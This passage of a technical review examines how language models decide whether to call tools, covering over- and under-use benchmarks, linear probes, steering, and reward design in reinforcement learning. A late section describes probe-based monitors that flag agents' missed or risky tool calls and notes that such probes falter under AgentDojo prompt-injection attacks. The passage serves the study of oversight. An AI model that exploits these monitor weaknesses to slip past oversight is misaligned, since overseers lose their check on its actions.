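accuracy cost per saved call = percentage points of accuracy lost / calls saved per task
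```

Telling six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly suppressed useful calls along with wasteful ones. On easy tasks, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per task and lost 6.3 points of accuracy, or about 11 points per call avoided. On hard tasks, they made 0.35 fewer calls and lost 11.1 points, or about 32 per call avoided.

Under the decision rule, if dropping a call lowers accuracy by 32 points on average, the call is worth keeping unless its cost exceeds 0.32 times the value of a right answer. But when Llama-3.3-70B made 0.41 fewer calls per task of medium difficulty, its accuracy rose by 2 points, which suggests that some of the calls had been doing harm.

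The number of points lost per call saved is unreliable when a method saves very few calls. An instruction to use tools "only if necessary" saved just 0.04 calls per hard task and lowered the score by 1.9 points, or roughly 44 points per call. Rounding in the 0.04 alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 42 to 54.

Each of these measures of the decision to call a tool misses some failures. A model may correctly leave an irrelevant tool alone but then decline to answer a question it could have answered had no tool been offered. The four-outcome table would record this as correct restraint. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests whether offering a tool causes this failure by asking each question both with and without a tool available. *When2Call* (2025) tests whether a model that should not call a tool picks the right alternative, such as asking the user for more information.

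Long tasks are harder to judge because an agent may make dozens of calls and need only some of them. *AdaVDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions about videos, tests each call separately. It counts a call as necessary if the call found useful information that the same model cannot recover without it. This is a good test for isolated calls, but it could mislead when two searches find the same fact. Each search might look unnecessary because the other is still there, even though the agent needed one of them.

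### When the model's knowledge is not enough

Some tasks require a tool however capable the model is, such as fetching the latest weather forecast or booking a flight. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) describes a Rubik's Cube behind an interface that shows one face at a time. An agent can reason perfectly about that face and still not know the colours on the others. A fixed label for whether a tool is needed suits these tasks, because the answer is the same for every model. Sun and colleagues ensure that their hardest knowledge questions require a tool by asking about invented events and entities, which no model could have learned about in training.

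When a task requires an action, such as booking a flight, a grader who reads only the replies could wrongly label the tool unnecessary, because a model without the tool might claim in ten out of ten replies that it booked the flight.

The ten-run test can also give misleading results for questions about current facts, because repeating a question reveals random errors but not outdated knowledge that every run shares. Suppose a model has to give a central bank's interest rate, and the bank has not changed the rate since the model's training data ended. All ten answers will be right, so the tool will count as unnecessary. But nothing in the training data could show that the rate was still the same, and after the bank next changes it, all ten answers will be wrong.

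The decision rule can handle such questions if accuracy without the tool accounts for the chance that the fact has changed. If there is a 10% chance that the bank has moved its rate, a model that always reproduces the old rate is right only 90% of the time. With a search tool that is right 97% of the time, the search is worth making if the penalty for a call is 0.05 but not if it is 0.10, as in the earlier example.

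## How closely models' tool calls match their needs

Early measurements suggested that models overused tools. *SMART*, from February 2025, describes a small experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, with and without tools. The models called tools unnecessarily more than 30% of the time, and Llama did so on over half of all questions. Sometimes a tool led a model to a wrong answer on a question it had got right without one.

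The researchers also tested two agent systems of the time, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 questions that needed no tools. Both systems had instructions to use tools only when necessary, but they used tools anyway and took about ten times as long as the GPT model alone. In one case, AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer.

Later studies found underuse as well, sometimes in the same models.

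### Errors in both directions

Cheng and colleagues tested four small open models. The mismatch rate ranged from 26.5% to 54.0% on arithmetic with a calculator, and from 30.8% to 41.8% on the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA with a search tool.

Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, making unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the problems and skipping necessary ones on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B mostly underused it, skipping necessary calls on 39.0% and making unnecessary ones on 15.0%. On the factual questions, though, Qwen3-8B skipped necessary searches (17.9%) more often than it made unnecessary ones (13.2%).

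These percentages partly reflect how often each model needs help. The counts that Cheng and colleagues publish also allow a more direct comparison, between how often a model calls the tool when it needs it and how often it calls when it doesn't:

| Model and tool | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatch rate | Mismatch rate if it never called |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, calculator | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.4% |
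| Qwen3-4B, calculator | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, calculator | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, calculator | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, search | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, search | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, search | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, search | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

The models' calls are only loosely related to their needs. Llama-3.2-3B was more likely to use the calculator on problems it could reliably solve alone than on others. In every row except Llama-3.1-8B with the calculator, a model that never called a tool would have had a lower mismatch rate. But the mismatch rate counts an unnecessary call and a missed one as equally bad, so this result is not a reason to take the tools away.

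These figures count a tool as necessary if the model fails even once in ten attempts, but a different rule would not remove the errors. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 49.1% of the problems but needed it on only 16.3%, even under a fifteen-attempt rule, so at least 32.8% of the problems involved an unnecessary call. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on 28.2% of the problems but needed it on 46.7%, even under a more lenient five-attempt rule, so it missed a necessary call on at least 18.5% of them.

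### What instructions change

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, When2Tool, to test whether developers can correct such errors by telling a model when to use tools. Its 18 environments cover calculations, factual knowledge and long procedures, and each has its own type of task and simulated tools. In 15 environments each task is a single problem, while in the other three each task has three steps, with each later step depending on the result of the one before.

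Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In an easy task, the model might have to give the output of `print(2+3)`, while in a hard one it has to trace a program through 20 rounds of a loop. Without tools, the six models tested solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

With no particular instruction about tools, the models each made about 2,100 to 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-problem tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three quarters of the benchmark's easy tasks unaided. Qwen3-1.7B made 864, but this is weaker evidence of overuse because it can solve only 37% of the easy tasks alone. A model can make several calls on one task, so the totals don't show what share of tasks involved a call.

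Sun and colleagues then varied the instruction. Qwen3-32B responded like this:

| Instruction about tools | Calls on 2,250 tasks |
|---|---:|
| Tool use is mandatory | 2,559 |
| No particular instruction | 2,404 |
| Use only if necessary | 2,394 |
| Expensive, use sparingly | 1,912 |
| Do not use any tools | 451 |

Asking the model to call tools only when necessary made almost no difference. Describing tools as expensive cut its calls by a fifth and its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the same wording cut Qwen3-14B's calls by more than half, from 2,211 to 1,020, and its accuracy by 16 points. A developer who tuned the wording on one model could therefore lose a lot of accuracy by reusing it on another.

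The six models still made some tool calls when tools were prohibited. The prohibition lowered their accuracy by an average of 28.7 points overall and 41.4 points on hard tasks.

### Asking the model to think about it first

Another remedy is to have the model consider in writing whether it needs a tool before it acts. This worked fairly well for Qwen3-14B. With no other instruction about tools, the extra step reduced its tool calls from 2,211 to 1,589, though its accuracy also fell from 93.7% to 92.0%.

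The two Llama models wrote that they were going to call a tool but almost never produced a request that the harness could run. Llama-3.1-8B made only 2 valid calls on the 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama-3.3-70B made none, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

Both models ended up doing worse than they did without tools. On the full benchmark, which includes the three-step tasks, they scored 42.7% and 53.0% without tools. A scoring system that only checks for calls would count all this as underuse, but the models often expressed the right decision in their text without putting it in the required format.

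Llama-3.3-70B seemed to overuse tools on single problems, but it underused them on tasks that chained three steps together. On 450 three-step tasks, it made 985 calls, or about two per task, and got 62.4% right. When told that tool use was mandatory, it made 1,243 calls and got 77.8% right.

Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, called tools too often. On the three-step tasks, it made 1,180 calls and its accuracy was only 21.2%. Telling it that tools were expensive reduced the calls to 397 and raised its accuracy to 41.3%. When it also had to reason first, it made 175 calls and its accuracy rose to 60.6%. For a model this small, managing a series of calls may have been harder than computing the answers internally.

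### Does offering a tool make easy questions harder?

An unnecessary tool call wastes money and time, and could also make the answer wrong. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested this on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with a Python interpreter as the tool. Each model first tried every question eight times without Python. The researchers classed a question as simple for that model if at least half of these attempts were right, and as complex otherwise. The model then tried each question eight more times with Python available.

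On simple questions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.3% to 95.0% with access to Python, and Gemini 3's fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. On complex questions, the scores rose from 11.2% to 17.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 11.9% to 62.9% for Gemini 3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that tools help on hard problems and hurt performance on simple ones.

The design exaggerates both changes because the researchers sorted the questions by their scores without tools and then used those same scores as the baseline. The paper mentions no separate set of attempts for the baseline.

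Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. If it gets four or more of the eight attempts right, the question counts as simple, and the baseline in such cases averages 61%. If it gets three or fewer right, the question counts as complex, and the baseline averages 31%. Eight new attempts would average 50% in either case. Because of this regression to the mean, the model would appear to get 11 points worse on simple questions and 19 points better on complex ones, even if the tool had no effect.

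Combining the two groups removes the distortion, because the result no longer depends on how luck sorted the questions. The paper gives the size of each group, which makes it possible to calculate the overall scores:

| Model | All questions, no tool | All questions, tool offered | Change | Reported change on simple questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 91.5% | −3.8 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 85.2% | 83.0% | −2.2 | −11.5 |
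| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3% | 91.8% | −4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 94.6% | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.3% | 34.2% | −43.2 | −49.2 |

All five models still do worse with the tool available, so regression to the mean cannot explain the whole effect. It could explain much of Gemini 3's loss on simple questions, which is 11.5 points, compared with 2.2 points across all questions. But some of that difference may be genuine, since gains on hard questions would offset losses on easy ones. GPT-5.2's loss barely changes between the two measures. It got nearly every simple question right on every attempt, so luck had little effect on its result.

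Some of the other scores look unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36% without tools by the same calculation, less than half the score of the tiny Llama-3.2-3B, probably because of a fault in running or grading the test. On the simple questions in a harder set of competition problems, GPT-5.2 fell from 99.8% to 52.3% when it had Python. That drop is so large that a technical problem seems at least as likely as a real loss of ability.

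### Harm without a call

Zeng and colleagues suggest that calls fill the model's context with useless text that interferes with its reasoning. GPT-5.2's results on GSM8K do not fit this explanation well. The model made 0.10 calls per simple question, so at most one attempt in ten included a call. For calls to explain its loss of 4.3 points, they would have had to cause wrong answers in more than four in ten of the attempts that used them.

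The mere presence of a tool may stop a model from answering, even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, offering six models a related but useless tool cut the share of questions they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although the model called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A benchmark that counts only unnecessary calls would miss most of this drop.

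### Call rates and what the model can do alone

Zeng and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment. They had models answer questions from GSM8K and 60 problems from the AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for school students, 1,024 times each without tools. They grouped the questions by the share of correct answers and compared these scores with the results of eight attempts with Python. With so many attempts without tools, the standard error of a question's score is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance has little effect on the grouping.

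Python still lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on questions that the model got right more than about 80% of the time without it. Python helped most on questions that the model got right 20% to 40% of the time alone. For Gemini 3, that range was around 10% to 30%.

Zeng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how often models called tools and how well they scored without them. If calls followed need, models would call less often as their unaided scores rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it almost always got right without tools, yet it and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they almost always got wrong.

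The lack of calls on the hardest questions may not be a mistake. Many of these are probably competition problems, where the hard part is finding an approach, and Python may not help with that. This reasoning does not justify the calls on easy questions. The exact number of those calls is uncertain, since elsewhere in the paper Qwen3-8B makes only about 0.6 calls per GSM8K question, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

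### Searching under a budget

The experiments by Wu and colleagues show how widely models differ when they face the same choice. On the task of describing 500 names, five of the seven models had these scores for factual accuracy, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (searches 0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
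| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

In hindsight, each of these models should have searched for roughly 40% to 60% of the names. Mistral never searched, Llama always did, and GPT-5.5 searched for about a third. GPT-5.5 gained nothing on average from searching, which suggests its good and bad searches cancelled out.

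GPT-OSS-120B's searches mostly matched its own answers about whether it needed help. Llama searched regardless of its answer, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. GPT-5.5 also misjudged its real needs, so it ran some searches it didn't need and skipped some that would have helped.

A limited budget makes such errors worse, because each wasted call uses up one that could have helped elsewhere. The researchers found that models often exceeded explicit budgets, and that information about costs sometimes made their choices worse. They also compared the calls a model would make before its budget ran out with the calls that would have helped most.

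That comparison is rather unfair to the models. The researchers kept each model's first calls, up to the limit, and discarded the rest. An agent that receives questions one at a time has no information about whether harder ones are coming, so some of the gap reflects the order of the questions rather than poor judgement. A fairer test would show the model all the questions first and ask it to choose which ones to use its calls on.

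A stricter budget for tool calls sometimes improved accuracy. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When the researchers allowed calls on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The model often failed to use the calculator properly, so most of its calls did more harm than good.

### One model, different verdicts

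Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of problems in that experiment but on only 28% in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Llama 3.1 8B is even less consistent. It overused tools on GSM8K in *SMART* and made more than 1.5 calls per task in Sun and colleagues' experiments. When Cheng and colleagues offered it a calculator, it made a call on only 19% of problems and skipped 74% of the calls it needed.

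In *ToolFailBench*, which covers questions from fields such as finance, medicine and law, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98.4% of the tasks that did not require one. On tasks that did require one, it failed to make a valid call 20.6% of the time.

The studies differ in their tasks, tools, prompts and call formats, any of which could produce such differences. An overuse rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a developer who changes the harness has to measure the rate again.

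### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, doing tasks that take one or two tool calls. The newest leading model in any of these studies is an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, so the studies do not show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

The more recent commercial models in *ToolFailBench* skipped necessary tool calls far more often than they made unnecessary ones. Grok-4.3 skipped the tool on 11.8% of the tasks that required it, GPT-5.4-Mini on 14.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15.6%. All three made unnecessary calls on less than 1% of the other tasks. Every model in the main comparison except two Llama models showed the same pattern, skipping 11.8% to 28.5% of necessary calls and making unnecessary ones at most 1.6% of the time.

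Two features of the benchmark help explain this. Its prompt specifies when to call a tool and when to answer directly, so models can avoid unnecessary calls partly by following instructions. The tools also return invented values that contradict what a model might plausibly remember, so a model that relies on its memory will be wrong without any warning. On a different benchmark, where every available tool was irrelevant to the question, Zeng and colleagues found that leading models correctly refrained from calling a tool only 80.2% of the time, and open models 62.5%.

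Evidence on longer tasks comes mainly from agents that answer questions about images. *ToolGate* made an agent commit to an answer immediately before and after each tool call. The answer stayed the same after 78.3% of calls, changed from wrong to right after 11.8%, and changed from right to wrong after 9.9%. Some calls that left the answer unchanged may still have helped in combination with others.

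*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) judged calls by whether the agent needed the information and went on to use it. For SenseNova-MARS-8B, an existing image agent, 69.0% of calls passed this test. The agent made several calls per question, which gave it more chances to make an unnecessary one, and it answered only 39.0% of the questions correctly with no unnecessary calls.

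## Whether models misjudge their need for a tool or fail to act on it

A model that calls a tool needlessly may be misjudging its ability or failing to act on a correct judgement. Zeng et al. argue that models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. Sun et al. and Cheng et al. argue that a model's activations contain information about whether it needs a tool, but that this information does not determine whether it calls one.

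### The case for misjudgement

To judge whether a tool call would help enough to justify the resources it uses, a model has to rely on its own estimates of how accurate it would be with and without the tool. Zeng and colleagues propose that models underestimate what they can do alone and overestimate what tools can do.

If a tool raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 97% and each call carries a penalty of 0.10, the call is not worth making because the gain is only 0.07. But if the model estimates its own accuracy at 70% and the tool's at 100%, the gain appears to be 0.30 and the model makes the call.

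Zeng and colleagues found that models called tools no less often on questions they could answer reliably alone. This is behavioural evidence that models misjudge their need for a tool, but the researchers did not measure the models' estimates of that need. A model would behave the same way if its estimates were accurate but it didn't use them when deciding whether to call a tool. The researchers also trained models to prefer answers with fewer calls, and the number of calls fell, but that training could work without changing the models' estimates.

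Cheng and colleagues provide some more direct support, although they favour the other explanation. Before letting four models start, they asked each one whether it needed a tool. On arithmetic, the correlation between the models' answers and their actual needs was 0.07 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The models then mostly acted on their answers, going against them on 2% to 20% of problems.

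Zeng and colleagues' account predicts that models will judge their need for a tool poorly and then act consistently with that judgement. But a model that has just written "no" is likely to stay consistent with it, so finding this consistency reveals little about how models decide when nobody asks.

### How a linear probe works

To look for information that a model does not express, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the model's activations. Sun and colleagues did this in four steps:

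1. They labelled each task as needing a tool if the model failed it in one attempt without tools.
2. They ran the model on each prompt and saved its activations at the last token, before it had written anything. For Qwen3-1.7B, this gives 2,048 numbers at each of 29 layers, or 59,392 per task.
3. They fitted a logistic regression to 900 training tasks. This method finds a weight for each number and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

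```
probability that a tool is needed = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))
```

4. They tested the probe on 2,250 tasks that they had not used for fitting.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The last step is essential because a regression with 59,392 weights could fit 900 training labels perfectly even if the labels were random.

Sun and colleagues report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The six models' probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96. The probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.94, although this model produced no valid tool calls when it had to reason first about whether it needed one.

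Cheng and colleagues used stricter labels, based on ten attempts per question, and trained a separate probe at each layer and token position. They scored the probes with the same correlation measure as for the models' yes-or-no answers. Accuracy would be misleading, because a probe that always predicted "not needed" would be right on 85.6% of the arithmetic problems for Qwen3-8B.

The need for a tool was fairly easy to predict on arithmetic but harder on factual questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation reached 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and at 40% on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the expression, while the difficulty of a factual question is hard to judge from its wording.

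### Need or surface difficulty?

If a question's difficulty is visible in its text, a probe might predict the need for a tool without detecting the model's estimate of its own ability. Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems range from 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 single-digit terms. A classifier that counted digits and terms could probably predict many of the model's failures.

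Sun and colleagues' probes also work within each difficulty level, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96, so they do more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixes the same 15 kinds of task that appear in the training set, so a probe could learn which kinds the model usually fails.

Testing a probe on unfamiliar tasks helps to rule this out. Sun and colleagues found that probes trained on three of the five environments in a category worked almost as well as probes trained on all five. However, they tested the probes on all five environments, so most of the test tasks were of a familiar kind.

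The researchers got better evidence from a harder test, in which they applied the Qwen3-4B probe, without retraining, to six sets of search questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 on the original benchmark to between 0.67 and 0.80. Probes trained on the search questions scored 0.64 to 0.84, so much of the drop probably comes from harder material. Operand length cannot explain the probe's success on factual questions, but the probe could still be detecting other surface cues, such as obscure names.

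Sun and colleagues also trained a probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, then compared it with the need probe as a guide for Qwen3-4B's tool calls. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model got 84.8% right with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Labels based on the model's own failures therefore seem to improve accuracy, but only slightly in this comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the need probe to be independent of surface difficulty.

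In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related question, which tool a request calls for. As a control, they gave only the request to a separate text encoder, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The encoder's output identified the right tool about as well as the agent model's activations did. Because the request itself contained this information, finding it in the activations did not show that the model was preparing to use that tool.

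The researchers then shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed a model's choice for the same request. In 172 of these cases, Gemma 3 4B's activations matched the choice it made with the order it was shown, and in 75 they matched its choice with the other order. For Qwen 3 4B, the split was even, at 76 each. Llama 3.1 8B also failed the test, so only Gemma passed.

A similar control for tool need could compare two models on the same questions. Researchers could train one probe on Qwen's activations and another on Llama's, both to predict Qwen's failures. If the Qwen probe did no better than the Llama probe, it would be detecting how difficult the questions are in general. If it did much better, Qwen's activations would contain information specific to Qwen's ability.

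### Where the errors arise

Cheng and colleagues divide each decision into two stages, recognising the need for a tool and acting on it. They use the need probe's output at the last token and last layer as a stand-in for recognition. They count a recognition error when the probe is wrong and the model acts in line with it, and an execution error when the probe is right and the model does the opposite. When both stages fail, the errors cancel out and the decision is correct by accident.

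In their diagrams for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, execution errors far outnumber recognition errors. In a separate experiment on held-out questions, the researchers forced each model to call a tool when the probe predicted a need and to answer directly otherwise. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, which means the probe was wrong on 9.4% of problems. Recognition errors can therefore explain at most 9.4 of the original 41.6 points. Execution errors must explain at least the other 32.2 points, or 77% of the total.

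| Model and questions | Mismatch rate | Mismatch rate when following the probe | Minimum share of execution errors | Execution share if the probe always predicted "not needed" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% | 48% |

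The last column, calculated from the published counts for all questions, shows a problem with this method. Even with a probe that always predicted "not needed", and so contained no information about any question, the method would attribute 92% of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic errors to execution, because nearly all of them are unnecessary calls. A high execution share therefore does not by itself show that a model recognised its need correctly.

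Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic results are better evidence, since at least 61% of its errors count as execution errors, compared with 22% for the uninformative probe. On factual questions, the minimum share of execution errors is below half for both models, so these figures cannot confirm that most errors arise at execution.

The real probes contain useful information, since following them led to fewer mismatches in all four cases than never calling a tool would have. But any good predictor of failure would improve decisions, including one that detected only how hard the question was.

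### What perpendicular directions can show

Cheng and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict whether the model was about to call a tool. These worked well on both kinds of question. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation reached 0.4 at 99% of positions on arithmetic and at 90% on TruthfulQA.

Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The researchers compared the directions for need and for the coming call using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the two Qwen models, the directions partly aligned in some middle layers on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token, where the network produces its next token, they were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-70B's final layer, the similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

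Cheng and colleagues conclude that need and action have become decoupled, which would explain why models fail to call a tool when they need one. But perpendicular directions do not rule out a causal link. For example, an earlier layer could use a number in the activations that represents need to compute another that represents the coming call, and the two numbers would still lie on perpendicular axes.

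Need could also influence the decision to call a tool before the late layers. Gong and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the difference between calling and not calling formed mainly in layers 20 to 23 of 36. If the same is true of arithmetic, that influence could leave no alignment in the final layers. The low similarity between the two probes may also partly result from the mismatch itself, since the researchers trained them on labels that often disagreed.

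### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Gong and colleagues changed Qwen3-8B's internal signal for the request verb to test whether it affects the model's decision to call a tool. They copied the layer 24 activations from a prompt asking the model to "write" a function into its run on a matching "discuss" prompt. The model then began a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt, although the text still asked for a discussion.

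Gong and colleagues also traced part of what prevents a call. The word "discuss" activates features that counteract the harness template's push towards a call. Switching off the five strongest of these features raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 25.5%. Gong and colleagues describe some of the features as signalling that a tool is unnecessary, but in this experiment "unnecessary" depends on what the user asked for, not on whether the model could do the task alone.

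A test of the model's own need could work like this:

1. Find pairs of problems with the same form and length, where the model reliably solves one but not the other.
2. Train a probe to tell them apart, and check it on new pairs.
3. While the model processes a problem it can solve, shift its activations along the probe's direction towards "tool needed", without changing the prompt.
4. Compare its call rate with the rate after an equally large shift in a random direction.

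If the probe fails on the new pairs, it was probably detecting surface difficulty rather than need, which would suggest that the model misjudges its need for a tool. If the probe works but the shift does not change the call rate, that would suggest that the model registers the need but fails to act on it. If the shift produces calls, the signal influences the decision, and the bad calls must come from errors in the signal or from stronger influences such as the template.

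Cheng and colleagues reversed most of the wrong decisions by shifting activations along the call direction, but they describe their evidence on need as correlational. They argue that shifting the need direction would be meaningless because no output shows what a model recognises. But the call rate is observable, and the dispute is about whether need affects it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a similar intervention on models that reason in writing. The researchers suppressed or added the signal for a coming tool call and examined how the written reasoning changed, to test whether it justifies a decision the network has already made.

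Formatting errors may be a simpler explanation for some missed calls. *ASA* (2026) finds that a probe can almost perfectly separate tasks that need a tool from those that don't, even when the model does not reliably start a call. It points out that a call requires an exact marker and correctly formatted arguments. This fits the Llama models that announced calls but never produced valid ones. But formatting errors cannot explain unnecessary calls, which make up most of Qwen3-8B's errors on arithmetic.

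The model's activations contain information that could improve its tool calls, but that information may only describe the question. We can't conclude that the model knows it needs a tool without an experiment on matched problems.

### Sparse features as a monitor

A probe can be useful for oversight even if the model does not use the signal the probe detects. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor that estimates, before each action, whether an agent needs a tool and how risky its next tool call is. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can label these features and see which ones triggered a warning.

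Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent runs, using GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They counted a tool as needed if the reference answer for that step was a tool call, so the labels do not depend on what each model could do alone. On held-out steps, about half of which needed a tool, the probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes trained directly on the activations were more accurate, at 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma. They accept this loss of accuracy in exchange for warnings that people can inspect.

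In a test on 760 held-out episodes, GPT-OSS missed 34.2% of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those misses. But the probe also wrongly predicted a need on 23% of the held-out steps that required no tool. If that error rate also held for the steps where the model correctly made no call, more than four in ten of the probe's missed-call warnings would be false.

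The risk probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but labelling every call low-risk would have been 88.8% accurate. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, such as sending an email or deleting an account, and classed 17 of them as low-risk. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using keywords in the tools' names, so the labels do not reflect how much damage a particular call could do.

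Without retraining, the need probes agreed with the reference answers in BFCL, a standard benchmark for tool calling, on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The models' published error rates imply that about 88% of the steps required a tool, so a monitor that always predicted "needed" would have done at least as well.

The feature labels raise the same doubt about surface cues, because some of the strongest features for tool need were labeled as numbers, mathematical expressions, punctuation and formal language. When Tatsat and Shater removed the top ten features for GPT-OSS, the probe's prediction changed on four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed the prediction on only one step. They point out that this tests which features the probe relies on, not which ones cause the model to call a tool.

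Monitors also have to work when someone is trying to manipulate the agent. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tested this with three models on 96 groups of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Probes trained under normal conditions were not consistently better at detecting incorrect behaviour than simple measures of uncertainty, such as the probability the model gave to the tokens in its call. When the attack tried to override the system's instructions, all the simpler measures did better than the probe for Qwen2.5-14B.

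## How training and steering change the decision to call

Developers can train or steer a model to change when it calls tools. Training alters the model's weights, while steering intervenes as the model runs, without changing the weights. Training can also change the decision to call by accident. For example, a reward that depends only on the final answer gives the model no reason to avoid needless calls.

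### Why rewarding only right answers breeds calls

Many agents learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the software compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

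```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, including its tool calls. A negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. One attempt is right with no calls, one is right with four calls, and two are wrong. The table shows the advantages when only the answer counts, and when each call in a right attempt costs 0.1:

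| Attempt | Reward for the answer only | Advantage | Reward with calls charged | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, no calls | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Right, four calls | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.47 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.94 |

When the reward depends only on the answer, training reinforces the four calls as strongly as it reinforces answering without any, even if three of the four were useless. Equal reinforcement alone would not increase the number of calls, but calls sometimes improve accuracy. If attempts with calls are right 91% of the time and attempts without them 90%, calls are slightly more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts, and no penalty offsets this. Zeng and colleagues make the same argument using the decision rule, under which any gain in accuracy, however small, justifies a call that carries no penalty.

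As they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward only for right answers, its tool calls on AIME competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. That exceeded their estimate of the most calls a successful attempt should need. But they made the estimate before reinforcement learning, when the model presumably solved fewer problems, so it is an unreliable upper limit for the trained model.

Some of the extra calls probably helped. After full training, the model's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 2.9% to 23.3% on the 2025 ones. The larger Qwen2.5-32B also made more calls on these problems after training, but its calls on the easy GSM8K questions fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per question. So rewarding right answers often produces overuse, but doesn't always increase calls on questions the model can answer without a tool.

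### Charging for calls

The obvious remedy is to penalize each call, as in the right half of the table. The correct answer that used four calls still gets a positive advantage, but a smaller one than the correct answer that used none.

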